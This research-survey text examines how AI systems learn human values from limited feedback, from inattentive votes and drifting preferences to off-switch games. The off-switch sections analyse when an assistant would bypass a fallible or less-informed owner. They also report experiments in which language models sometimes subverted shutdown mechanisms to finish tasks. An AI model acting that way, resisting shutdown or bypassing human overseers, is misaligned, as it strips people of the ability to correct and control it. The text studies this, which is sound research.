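A larger analysis makes inattention a less likely explanation. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). They found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive, in log-odds, as Bradley–Terry scores predict. Two sizes of one model showed a similar pattern: Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. If people overlooked differences between answers that are hard to tell apart, votes between near-copies should be less decisive than predicted, not more. Bakshi and colleagues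 suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ.

Dropping ties may hide some inattention, since 44% of votes comparing versions of one model were ties, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But the multiplier was still 1.21 when Bakshi and colleagues kept all the ties and modelled them separately. Xing's algebra still holds, because it requires only that the multiplier varies between pairs, whatever the reason, but calling the multiplier "attention" is harder to defend for these votes.

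Bakshi and colleagues also show how to make the multipliers identifiable. They set each pair's multiplier according to how closely the two models are related, or how similar their answers are, and fix those measures before looking at any votes. This leaves one to three parameters instead of a free multiplier for every pair, but requires an assumption about which pairs share a multiplier.

### What response times add

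Xing's other study uses a task in which the true difference is known. Twenty-five participants completed 31,854 trials, each time choosing which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles and recorded each choice, how long it took and where the participant looked.

A single choice contained 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time contained 0.035 bits about how much closer. Participants took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold, with slopes from 0.45 to 2.70. When participants looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, their log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher. A default would produce this pattern, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are already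 inclined to choose it.

Xing notes that judging angles differs from judging preferences, and that response time depends on how difficult the choice is. The household assistant also can't measure sensitivity directly, as the experimenters did, because they already knew the true differences and the assistant is still trying to learn them.

A model of how people decide can partly fill the gap. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up at an average speed equal to the reward difference until it reaches a threshold:

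log-odds = 2 × threshold × difference

average time = threshold × tanh(threshold × difference) / difference

The threshold represents how cautious the person is. Choices alone reveal only the product of the threshold and the reward difference, as in Xing's model, but response times give a second equation, which lets us separate the two. Suppose the owner splits 60–40 on each of two questions but, excluding reading time, takes four times as long to answer one of them. The slower question then has twice the threshold and half the reward difference of the other.

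This works if inattention means settling for less evidence. If it means that the person takes in little of the evidence, then attention multiplies how fast evidence builds up, and choices and response times both depend on attention multiplied by the difference between the options. A patient owner who never finds the flood clause would look the same as one who considers the policies equally good. Sawarni and colleagues also note that reading time may vary with the text, which makes it harder to subtract. *ResponseRank* (2025) relies on a weaker assumption because it uses only the order of response times within a group, such as one person's answers.

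### Preferences and irrationality

Limited attention is one of many reasons why what people do can differ from what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider all of these reasons together. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains any biases the person has. They then suppose that a machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

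Any reward function can fit the behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. An owner who keeps buying the policy without flood cover may want that policy and be rational, want the opposite and get every decision wrong, or want nothing and act out of habit. For any action the machine takes, at least one of the possible reward functions gives a loss of at least half the worst possible loss.

Mindermann and Armstrong find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help identify what someone wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward function. Adding two minus signs turns a program for "wants this and is rational" into one for "wants the opposite and is perversely irrational". The explanations based on perfect rationality or pure habit are close to the shortest possible.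 An account that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it must also describe particular biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. Mindermann and Armstrong prove the results about the simple explanations, given a reasonable programming language, but only argue that the account people would find reasonable is longer.

An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand against a very confident opponent, Bob. She may want his money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that she will lose. These motives correspond to exactly opposite reward functions but lead to the same call. Looking inside Alice's head might show which motive she has, if we already knew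 how to interpret what we found.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions that observation alone can't provide. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need some too. Xing's model already contains two, that attention can't be negative and that there are no defaults. Together they rule out an owner who systematically chooses what they like less, which is why majorities still reveal a ranking.

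### How accurate the assumptions must be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a slightly wrong assumption about how people behave can cause almost unlimited error in the values learned from them. In tasks with a continuous range of actions, there is always some pattern of human behaviour that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but leads to a hugely wrong reward function. The proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions in the dataset.

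More hopefully, they also prove that if the probability of each action responds smoothly and strongly enough to the reward, the average squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Tests with simulated biases and human players of a lunar landing game supported this. But limited attention makes the condition harder to meet. In Xing's formula, the strength of the response is the Fisher information, which is proportional to the square of attention, so the guarantee weakens as attention falls and disappears at zero.

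Other results are similarly mixed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a robot learns the opposite of what a person wants because it is wrong about the options they had. But in simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), modelling the right type of irrationality often improved inference greatly, even when its assumed strength was wrong. This suggests that a rough model of inattention may be much better than none.

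### Two learners with the same answers

Return to the insurance policies, and suppose two assistants start with the same beliefs. Each gives a 90% probability to the policies being equally good for the owner, and 5% to each policy being much better, by a reward difference of 2. The owner answers twenty times and picks each policy ten times. (These numbers are invented.)

The first assistant uses the plain Bradley–Terry model, in which an owner with a strong preference would choose the better policy 88% of the time. Such an owner would be very unlikely to choose each policy ten times, so the assistant's probability of a large difference falls from 10% to about 1 in 50,000. The entropy falls from 0.57 bits to almost zero.

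The second assistant allows a 50% chance that the owner would miss a large difference altogether. The answers rule out a large difference that the owner noticed, but they don't count against one that the owner missed. The probability of a large difference falls to 5.3% and the entropy falls to 0.35 bits, and both stay there however many more even answers arrive.

If the flood clause matters, the first assistant is confidently wrong. It has treated twenty coin tosses as evidence about the owner's values, and the drop in its entropy measures only how strongly it trusts its model of the owner. Adding random doubt to its beliefs would raise the entropy without focusing that doubt on the small print.

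The second assistant is better justified in staying uncertain, because its uncertainty is about something the answers couldn't show. But its designer chose the 50%. If the designer had put the chance of missing a large difference at one in ten thousand, the assistant would have been almost as overconfident as the first. Both assistants received the same answers through the limited channel, so the channel alone didn't preserve the uncertainty.

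The second assistant's uncertainty is also permanent only if it keeps asking this kind of question. Xing argues that helping human evaluators is useful to the extent that it raises their attention on the comparisons that matter. If the assistant showed its owner the flood clause, restoring the owner's attention to 1, and the owner then chose the other policy ten times in a row, the probability that the other policy is much better would rise from 2.6% to 89%.

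## Values that change while the system is learning them

If the owner's values are fixed, a slow feedback channel only delays the assistant in learning them, because every answer stays useful. If the values change, old answers go out of date, and the assistant must learn the changes as well as the original values. A limit on the rate of feedback can then keep the assistant permanently uncertain about what the owner values.

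### The uncertainty that a week of change creates

Suppose the household assistant keeps track of 100 yes-or-no preferences, such as whether its owner wants organic milk or would accept a substitute brand. Each preference has a 1% chance of flipping every week, independently of the others. (These numbers are invented, like those in the assistant's later examples.) If the assistant knew a preference last week, its uncertainty about that preference now is:

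0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits

For all 100 preferences, that makes 8.1 bits a week. An average of one preference flips each week. About 1.9 of the bits come from the assistant not knowing how many flipped, and the other 6.2 come from it not knowing which ones.

The 8.1 bits are the entropy rate of the owner's values. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) describes the entropy rate of a steadily changing process as the uncertainty about its next state that remains after you know all the earlier ones. Values that change rarely or predictably have a low entropy rate.

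To know the current values at every moment, the assistant must receive at least as many bits a week as the entropy rate. Imagine that it did know all 100 preferences every week for T weeks. Its record of answers would then be enough to reconstruct the whole history of the owner's preferences, so the answers must contain as much information as that history does. The history contains up to 100 bits for the first week and 8.1 bits for each week after that. Over a long period the first 100 bits hardly matter, which leaves:

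bits received per week ≥ entropy rate of the values

### An owner who supplies five bits a week

An owner who supplies only 5 bits a week can't keep the assistant certain of their preferences. Even if the assistant started with perfect knowledge, it would have at least 3.1 bits of uncertainty after the first week. The uncertainty would then grow more and more slowly, because a possible flip adds less uncertainty to a preference the assistant is already unsure about. Even with the best possible questions, the uncertainty would level off at a minimum of about 15 bits, and the assistant would be wrong about at least two of the 100 preferences on average.

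Ordinary questions do worse. Suppose the owner gives five perfectly reliable answers a week, each about one preference, and the assistant works through the list in order. It returns to each preference every 20 weeks and is wrong about eight preferences on average. Because it can partly predict each answer, the five answers provide only about 3.2 bits of information.

The assistant could get a full bit of information by asking whether anything on a list of 69 preferences has changed since last week, because the chance that nothing has is almost exactly one half. But the owner would have to remember what they wanted last week and notice every change.

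A limit on the total number of queries is a bigger problem than a slow rate of queries. If the owner stopped answering, an assistant that had known all of the owner's preferences would be wrong about a third of them a year later.

The 8.1-bit figure also depends on the preferences changing independently. If they always flipped together in groups of ten, perhaps because the owner had a baby or changed jobs, there would be only ten separate things to track and the entropy rate would fall to 0.8 bits a week.

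### Why more than 8.1 bits may not be enough

An owner who gets one answer in ten wrong supplies at most 0.531 bits per answer, so 16 answers a week can carry up to 8.5 bits. This satisfies the condition, but the assistant still can't be certain of the owner's current preferences, because any answer may be wrong and no finite number of such answers rules out every mistake.

A noisy channel can carry information almost without error at rates up to its capacity, but only if the receiver can wait. In principle, answers given in April and May could correct errors in the answers from March, and by June the assistant could infer with near certainty what its owner wanted in March. However, it had to do the March shopping before it received those later answers.

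The amount of change also varies from week to week. In about 8% of weeks at least three preferences flip, and identifying which three of 100 flipped takes about 17 bits. A channel that carries 8.5 bits a week will fall behind in those weeks even if the answers contain no errors.

Control engineers study a similar problem, in which a controller must stabilise a machine using measurements sent over a limited channel. In the simplest version, any uncorrected deviation from the target is multiplied by a number λ, greater than one, at every step, and small disturbances keep adding new deviations. By the data-rate theorem, no controller can generally keep the deviation under control if the channel's capacity is less than log₂ λ bits per step. For a system with several unstable parts, the minimum capacity is the sum of the logarithms for each part. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency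 of anytime capacity for stabilization*, trace the result to work by Tatikonda and Mitter, which Nair and Evans extended to systems with unbounded disturbances.

If deviations grow by half at each step, the minimum is 0.58 bits per step. Sahai and Mitter show that one noiseless bit per step, indicating only whether the deviation is positive or negative, is enough for the controller to keep it within fixed limits. They also consider a channel that delivers an exact measurement half the time and nothing the rest of the time. Its capacity is infinite, because an exact number has endless digits, but the average squared deviation grows without limit. Each step multiplies the squared deviation by 2.25, with a half chance that no correction is possible, and 2.25 × 0.5 is more than one. The average size of the deviation stays limited, since 1.5 × 0.5 is less than one. Whether a channel is good enough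 therefore depends on both its capacity and how much harm large deviations do.

The minimum rate and the warning about noise both apply to learning values, but the runaway growth doesn't as long as the assistant only observes. Sahai and Mitter make this point with a passive observer that estimates the state of a machine someone else has already stabilised. The observer uses the same unreliable channel, but its average squared error stays limited because its mistakes don't affect the machine. Similarly, the assistant's mistake about organic milk doesn't make the owner's next change of mind any larger. When the rate is too low, the assistant therefore settles at a limited level of uncertainty instead of losing track completely. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models systems whose actions do change what people want.

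### Tracking the best action

The assistant doesn't need to know all 100 preferences to do this week's shopping. If its choices depend on only ten of them, the relevant entropy rate is 0.8 bits a week, and an owner who supplies 5 bits a week provides well over the minimum.

Min and Russo develop this idea for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees how that choice turned out, while the best action changes over time. They measure regret, which is how much worse the learner does than someone who always knows the best action, and prove that:

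average regret ≤ √(information ratio × entropy rate of the best action)

The information ratio is the price of learning: the squared regret that the learner incurs for each unit of information about the best action.

In one simulation, a website compares two versions of a page. The performance of both fluctuates rapidly, but mostly together, so which version is better changes only five times in 1,000 periods. The learners' regret depended on how quickly the gap between the versions changed and hardly at all on the shared fluctuations. An owner whose good mood improves their opinion of every product equally would create the same harmless kind of change.

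Min and Russo construct problems in which every learner's average regret always stays above a floor proportional to √(number of actions / average time before the best action changes). If the best action lasts four times as long, the floor halves. When the best action changes too quickly to follow, they suggest a more stable target. For example, the learner could aim to keep the same action until it becomes worse than the best one by more than a set amount. Learning this target takes fewer bits and, by design, gives up only a little performance.

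Min and Russo's closest parallel to the household assistant is a communication problem in which an observer who knows the changing state of the world sends messages to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can take the best action every time only if the messages carry more bits per period than the entropy rate of the best action. That minimum applies to the assistant too, but the observer can compress a long history into an efficient code, while an owner answers one question at a time and may not fully know their own values. The regret bounds are harder to transfer as well, because a bandit learner sees the reward from each action, while the assistant sees only what the owner tells it. Min and Russo also assume that the learner knows the probabilities of different changes and can't influence them.

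### Forgetting on purpose

A designer can make a system treat values as changing, whether or not they do. One way is to multiply the weight of every old answer by a forgetting factor each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the latest answer counts fully, the one before it counts as 0.9 of an answer, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. The total weight approaches 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the system never has more than ten answers' worth of evidence.

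Suppose an owner chooses between two shops each week and picks the one they really prefer 60% of the time. If the assistant weights all answers equally, enough of them can make it almost certain which shop the owner prefers. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the odds it assigns to either shop can never exceed 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one, even if the owner picks the same shop every week.

If the owner's preference is stable, this causes the assistant to keep making mistakes indefinitely, because a run of contradictory answers can always outweigh ten answers' worth of evidence. The assistant will favour the wrong shop about 19% of the time. An assistant that remembers everything would be wrong about 2% of the time after 100 answers and almost never after 1,000.

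Forgetting old answers helps when the owner changes their mind. Suppose the assistant has collected 1,000 answers when this happens. If it remembers everything, it will need about 1,000 more before the new answers balance the old ones, which would take 19 years at one answer a week. If it forgets, it typically switches to the owner's new view after seven new answers.

The amount of uncertainty that forgetting preserves also depends on how accurate the answers are. If the owner were right 80% of the time, ten answers' worth of evidence could still bring the odds to a million to one. And if the forgetting factor applies per week instead of per answer, the assistant can retain up to 100 answers' worth of evidence from an owner who answers ten questions a week. A designer who wants the assistant to stay uncertain therefore needs to know how accurate and how frequent the answers are before choosing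 the factor.

A Bayesian assistant needs no separate forgetting factor if its model includes how often preferences change. If the model gives each preference a 1% chance of flipping every week, then a week after the last answer, the assistant can be at most 99% sure of any preference, whatever the earlier answers were. Min and Russo show that in a simple model of gradual drift, this kind of updating gives observations exponentially less weight as they age.

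*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) tests forgetting, which means giving older labels less weight, in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When preferences had changed strongly, the standard method treated the newer labels as noise and learned the older preferences, which were more common in the data. The version with forgetting did significantly better, and it matched the standard method on data with no change. This suggests that forgetting can do very little harm, perhaps because a large dataset still contains plenty of evidence after the older labels are discounted. It could do more harm with a single owner who answers once a week, because that owner provides much less evidence.

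### How fast people change their minds

The right amount of forgetting depends on how quickly values change, which is hard to measure because careless answers also vary over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their own usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

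A person with fixed values who made a mistake one time in ten would score about 10% on the same measure, so these figures don't show that 6–20% of moral preferences changed.

The time between answers helps to separate random slips from real change. Random slips cause as much disagreement between answers an hour apart as a month apart, but real change causes more disagreement as the gap grows. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). This is evidence of some real change in how people decided, but not necessarily in what they valued. Some participants used fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered most to them or that they were tired.

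Smaller studies also suggest that much short-term variation is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments of pairs of AI responses after three days. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to identical content. In one case, a person rated a response 87 and later 54. The paper classifies only one of the 44 as an unstable but genuine preference.

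Over longer periods, people's general preferences seem fairly stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people about 22 months after they had described how they wanted an AI system to behave. When they saw their old descriptions, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But 47% edited the text when they had the chance. Some edits only tidied the wording, while others removed rules or added exceptions.

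These figures allow two estimates of the entropy rate. If only the 8% who didn't agree had changed their preferences, the rate of change was about 0.09% a week. If everyone who edited the text had changed theirs, it was about 0.7%. For 100 independent preferences, those rates create about 1 bit and 5.7 bits of uncertainty a week, so an owner who supplies 5 bits a week would meet the minimum at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Both estimates are crude, since each description covered several preferences and seeing an old answer may encourage people to agree with it.

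*HorizonBench* (2026) follows change more closely and includes a panel of 160 people who rated the same 52 preferences in seven surveys, two weeks apart. They also rated preferences connected to events they had planned. Data like these could help show whether preferences change independently or in groups, which greatly affects how many bits a system needs.

Even a system that measures changes in preferences perfectly must still decide which preferences to follow. Keswani and colleagues argue that it should adopt changes that come from reflection and ignore those caused by tiredness or lapses of attention, but they found that choices alone rarely reveal the cause. They recommend also asking people for their reasons. This uses more of the feedback channel, but it may keep the system from mistaking the owner's fatigue for a change in values.

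### Whether there is one set of values to track

The entropy-rate calculation assumes that each preference has a definite answer every week. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that there may be no true reward function for a system to learn. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function puts every outcome on a single scale, so if Berlin was right, no reward function can represent a person's values completely. The machine in an assistance game is uncertain which reward function the human has, but it assumes that the human has one. It could therefore become certain of the best-fitting candidate even if none of the candidates is true.

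Spizzirri also argues that AI systems change what our values mean. For example, a designer may define consent as explicit approval, and people may later approve things only because an AI system has built an emotional rapport with them. New answers don't fix this if the questions still use the old definition. Spizzirri accepts that regular updating is an improvement, but argues that current methods only replace one fixed target with a newer one. A forgetting factor has the same weakness, since it discards old answers but keeps the same list of 100 questions.

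The best reply is that a system can act well without a complete ranking of outcomes. The entropy-rate condition applies to anything definite that changes, including which actions the owner would accept this week, so it doesn't require a reward function. If the owner finds two options truly incomparable, the assistant has no hidden preference to discover, and it can choose either or ask.

Spizzirri anticipates part of this reply. When values conflict, a system has to weigh them, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking every time isn't practical on a large scale. This is a serious problem for a system that moderates millions of people's posts and must balance free expression against safety, but much less so for a shopping assistant with one owner. Spizzirri agrees that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

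The reply works less well against the argument about changing meanings. If a new yes-or-no question arises every week and the old answers don't help to predict the new one, the assistant needs one more bit a week, for a total of 9.1 bits a week. A slightly faster channel could supply the extra bit, but only if the assistant detects the new question.

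## The off-switch game and the deference that uncertainty supports

A household assistant can stay uncertain about its owner's values because the owner answers too few questions, overlooks details or keeps changing their mind. This uncertainty makes the assistant safer only if it lets the owner decide in cases where it is unsure. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot would let a human decide, using a simple model in which the human can switch the robot off.

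### Act, stop or wait

Suppose the assistant has found a new energy contract. Let U be the benefit to the owner of switching to it, which is negative if the switch would leave them worse off. The owner can tell whether the contract suits them but can't write down a formula for what they want, and the assistant has only a probability distribution over U. The assistant can switch contracts at once, which yields U, or turn itself off, which yields zero. It can also propose the contract and wait. The owner then either allows the switch, which yields U, or turns the assistant off, which yields zero. As in any assistance game, both are trying to get the best result for the owner.

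An owner who judges correctly allows the switch when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or zero. An assistant that doesn't wait has to rely on its average estimate of U. The difference is:

gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the assistant's beliefs. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or harmful. This gain is the value of information, which was £2 in the earlier example of the £20 delivery. An assistant that is sure U is positive gains nothing by waiting, even if it is unsure how large U is, just as it had no need to ask about delivery at £5.

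Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the gain for a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. When the mean μ is positive and the standard deviation is σ, the formula becomes:

gain from waiting = σ × φ(μ/σ) − μ × Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. With a mean of 1, the gain is 0.396 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5. Halving the uncertainty from 1 to 0.5 therefore cuts the gain by a factor of about 20.

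The gain from waiting reaches zero only when the uncertainty does, but the assistant stops waiting much sooner if asking has even a small downside. If bothering the owner subtracts 0.01 from the gain, the assistant stops waiting when the standard deviation falls to about 0.58, even though it still assigns a 4% probability to the action being harmful. An assistant that made one such decision a day without asking would act against its owner's interests about 15 times a year, although most of the mistakes would be small.

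The gain also depends on the owner's decision being linked to U. If lightning switched the assistant off at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, which can't exceed the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to explain why standard theories of decision-making often ignore uncertainty about rewards. A machine that can learn nothing more about the reward behaves the same if it replaces its uncertainty with an average. The off switch changes this, because a human who presses it provides information about what they want.

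### When the owner makes mistakes

People sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

They modelled human error with the Bradley–Terry curve, so that mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when a lot is. For a normal belief, the gain then has two parts:

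gain from waiting = variance × responsiveness − |mean| × chance that the owner overrules the assistant

Responsiveness is how much the owner's chance of allowing the action rises, on average, for each extra unit of U. The second term is what the assistant would lose by letting a random event overrule it equally often. Suppose the belief has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the owner makes the right choice 98% of the time when U is 1 but only 60% of the time when it is 0.1. The formula gives about 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06, compared with 0.083 for a perfect owner. (These and the other worked numbers for the household assistant are illustrative.)

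Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. Their model needs only the probability that the action is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the owner's chance of judging correctly in each case. If the owner has the same error rate whatever is at stake, their result simplifies to:

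gain from waiting = gain with a perfect owner − error rate × average size of U, ignoring its sign

This applies when the assistant would otherwise act, as it would in the following table, where U has a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation of U | Gain with a perfect owner | Gain if the owner errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which the assistant won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.306 | 22% |
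| 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.046 | 0.4% |

When the assistant has little uncertainty about U, it will wait only for an owner who almost never makes mistakes. If it is certain about U, any chance that the owner will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass them.

The gain from waiting depends on which mistakes the owner makes as much as on how many. The owner who erred mainly on trivial choices was wrong about 8% of the time, and the assistant still gained by waiting. If the same 8% of mistakes were unrelated to the stakes, waiting would bring a slight loss. It also matters whether the owner wrongly allows actions or wrongly blocks them. With a standard deviation of 1, waiting is better than acting by 0.042 if the owner never blocks a good action but allows half the harmful ones, and worse by 0.025 if the owner stops every harmful action but also blocks one good action in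 ten. An assistant that expects to do good therefore has a stronger reason to avoid a cautious owner than a careless one.

A designer might try to restore deference by making the assistant more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Suppose the evidence supports a standard deviation of 0.5 but the designer sets it to 2. The assistant would then wait for an owner who errs 5% of the time, although waiting makes the average result worse by 0.046. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations: the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Inflating the uncertainty reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

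### Uncertainty learned from a set of comparisons

In the original game, the robot's uncertainty is given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, connect it to preference learning. A human first sends the robot comparisons between options, which may contain mistakes. The robot estimates the human's preferences from these and decides whether to adopt a new option, keep the existing one or let the human choose. In their running example, the options are risottos with different amounts of butter.

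Benavoli and colleagues' main result is that a robot defers to a fallible human only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The benefit of deferring must also exceed the expected harm from human mistakes. If each message is penalised, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to an infallible human, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it already knows. They therefore advise people who value the off switch not to penalise communication with the robot.

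They tested this in 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons in each. One robot calculated a single best estimate of the human's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. Three others used different approximations of the full posterior. All three sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions. The robot with the single estimate had received the same 30 comparisons as the others, so a limited feedback channel doesn't produce deference if the learning method discards the remaining uncertainty.

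The simulated robots knew how often the human made mistakes and what kinds of preferences were likely. A real robot could record its uncertainty carefully and still misjudge it, as the assistant did when it mistook an owner's inattention for indifference between two insurance policies. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a human and a robot are unlikely to share a prior in practice.

### Options that a person can't compare

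Preference data usually come from people who have to choose one of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine what happens when a person can't rank the options. For example, an owner may be unable to say whether a cheaper contract is better than one that supports local wind farms. If the assistant insists on an answer, the owner may pick one today and the other next week. The assistant will probably interpret the reversal as a mistake and trust the owner less, which gives it less reason to defer.

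Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting the person say that the options are incomparable and using a model with several scales of value. The assistant can then rule out any option that is worse than another on every scale, without forcing the rest into a single ranking.

They propose a different solution for shutdown itself. They cite a result by Thornley that a useful agent will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will then try to bring about the outcome it prefers. To prevent this, they give a shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. A utility that allows such infinitely large differences in importance is called non-Archimedean.

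This kind of deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about U, so it could continue after the assistant had learned everything else about its owner. But designers would have to find a way to instil the priority, which Benavoli and colleagues say is hard to learn from preference data. An instruction alone may not be enough. They describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including Grok 4 and GPT-5 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's messages.

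### When the human and the AI know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that without this assumption, an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational human who wants the same outcome.

In one example, an AI has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

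| Person's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. Their best policy is to allow the code on the new system and stop it on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the person no longer blocks old code that would have worked on the old system.

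Telling the person more can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the game there are three systems, and the person at first sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the AI to wait every time. Once the person can see the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking and wait only with the other, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. If the AI still waited every time, the average would rise to at most 1.17.

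A limited channel between the AI and the human can have the same effect. If the AI can send enough different messages to report everything it observed, it can always let the human decide. Garber and colleagues construct games with fewer messages in which adding one more message changes the AI from always waiting for the human's decision to almost never waiting.

In these games, extra information never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally, so a person who fully trusted the AI's goals would have no reason to object if the AI waited less. The result is more worrying for someone who wants an off switch because those goals may be wrong. It also means that how often an AI defers is a poor measure of how well the human can oversee it.

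*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds costs for asking and overseeing. In one example, a warehouse robot has noticed a damaged shelf that its operator can't see. Taking an item from a damaged shelf has an average payoff of −840, compared with +430 from a sound one. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is damaged, so she expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot continue. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of damage was above 34%.

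If the operator doesn't treat the robot's question as evidence of danger, she will approve the action. The robot can predict this, and asking lowers the payoff by 100, so it goes ahead without asking and the load may topple onto the aisle. The robot is almost certain that the action is harmful, but this knowledge doesn't help because its question doesn't convey it to her.

The harm is avoidable if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator would then stop the robot whenever it asked. The robot still doesn't know whether she would object to the damage, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. In Tong's example the chance is 50%, and this shared understanding is worth an average of 96 per decision, including decisions with no hazard.

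The operator could also learn about the hazard by watching what happens, but in this example that would probably mean seeing a load fall. Tong shows that the robot may instead do better to ask repeatedly, even if the operator ignores the first question, because that question changes what she believes the next time. Tong also suggests asking few questions so that each one is informative. If the robot asks about everything, the operator has little reason to treat any question as a warning.

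### When leftover uncertainty makes a robot incorrigible

The off-switch game always gives the robot the option to wait. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a task without that option, in which leftover uncertainty prevents the human from correcting the robot.

A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already in place, and each player will add one more. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side.

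The robot interprets this literally, as if the human were working alone. A human who wanted the first shape would certainly put the next block at the side. A human who wanted the second could place the two remaining blocks in either order, so would start with the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the first shape is b, Bayes' rule gives:

posterior probability = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

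With a prior of 0.2, the posterior is only 0.33, even if the human never makes mistakes. The robot still considers the second shape more likely and puts its block on top. This happens whenever the prior is below one third. Starting on top doesn't help the human, because that fits only the second shape, which the robot will then finish with a block at the side. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls the robot incorrigible in the short term, since nothing the human can do will stop it from building the wrong shape.

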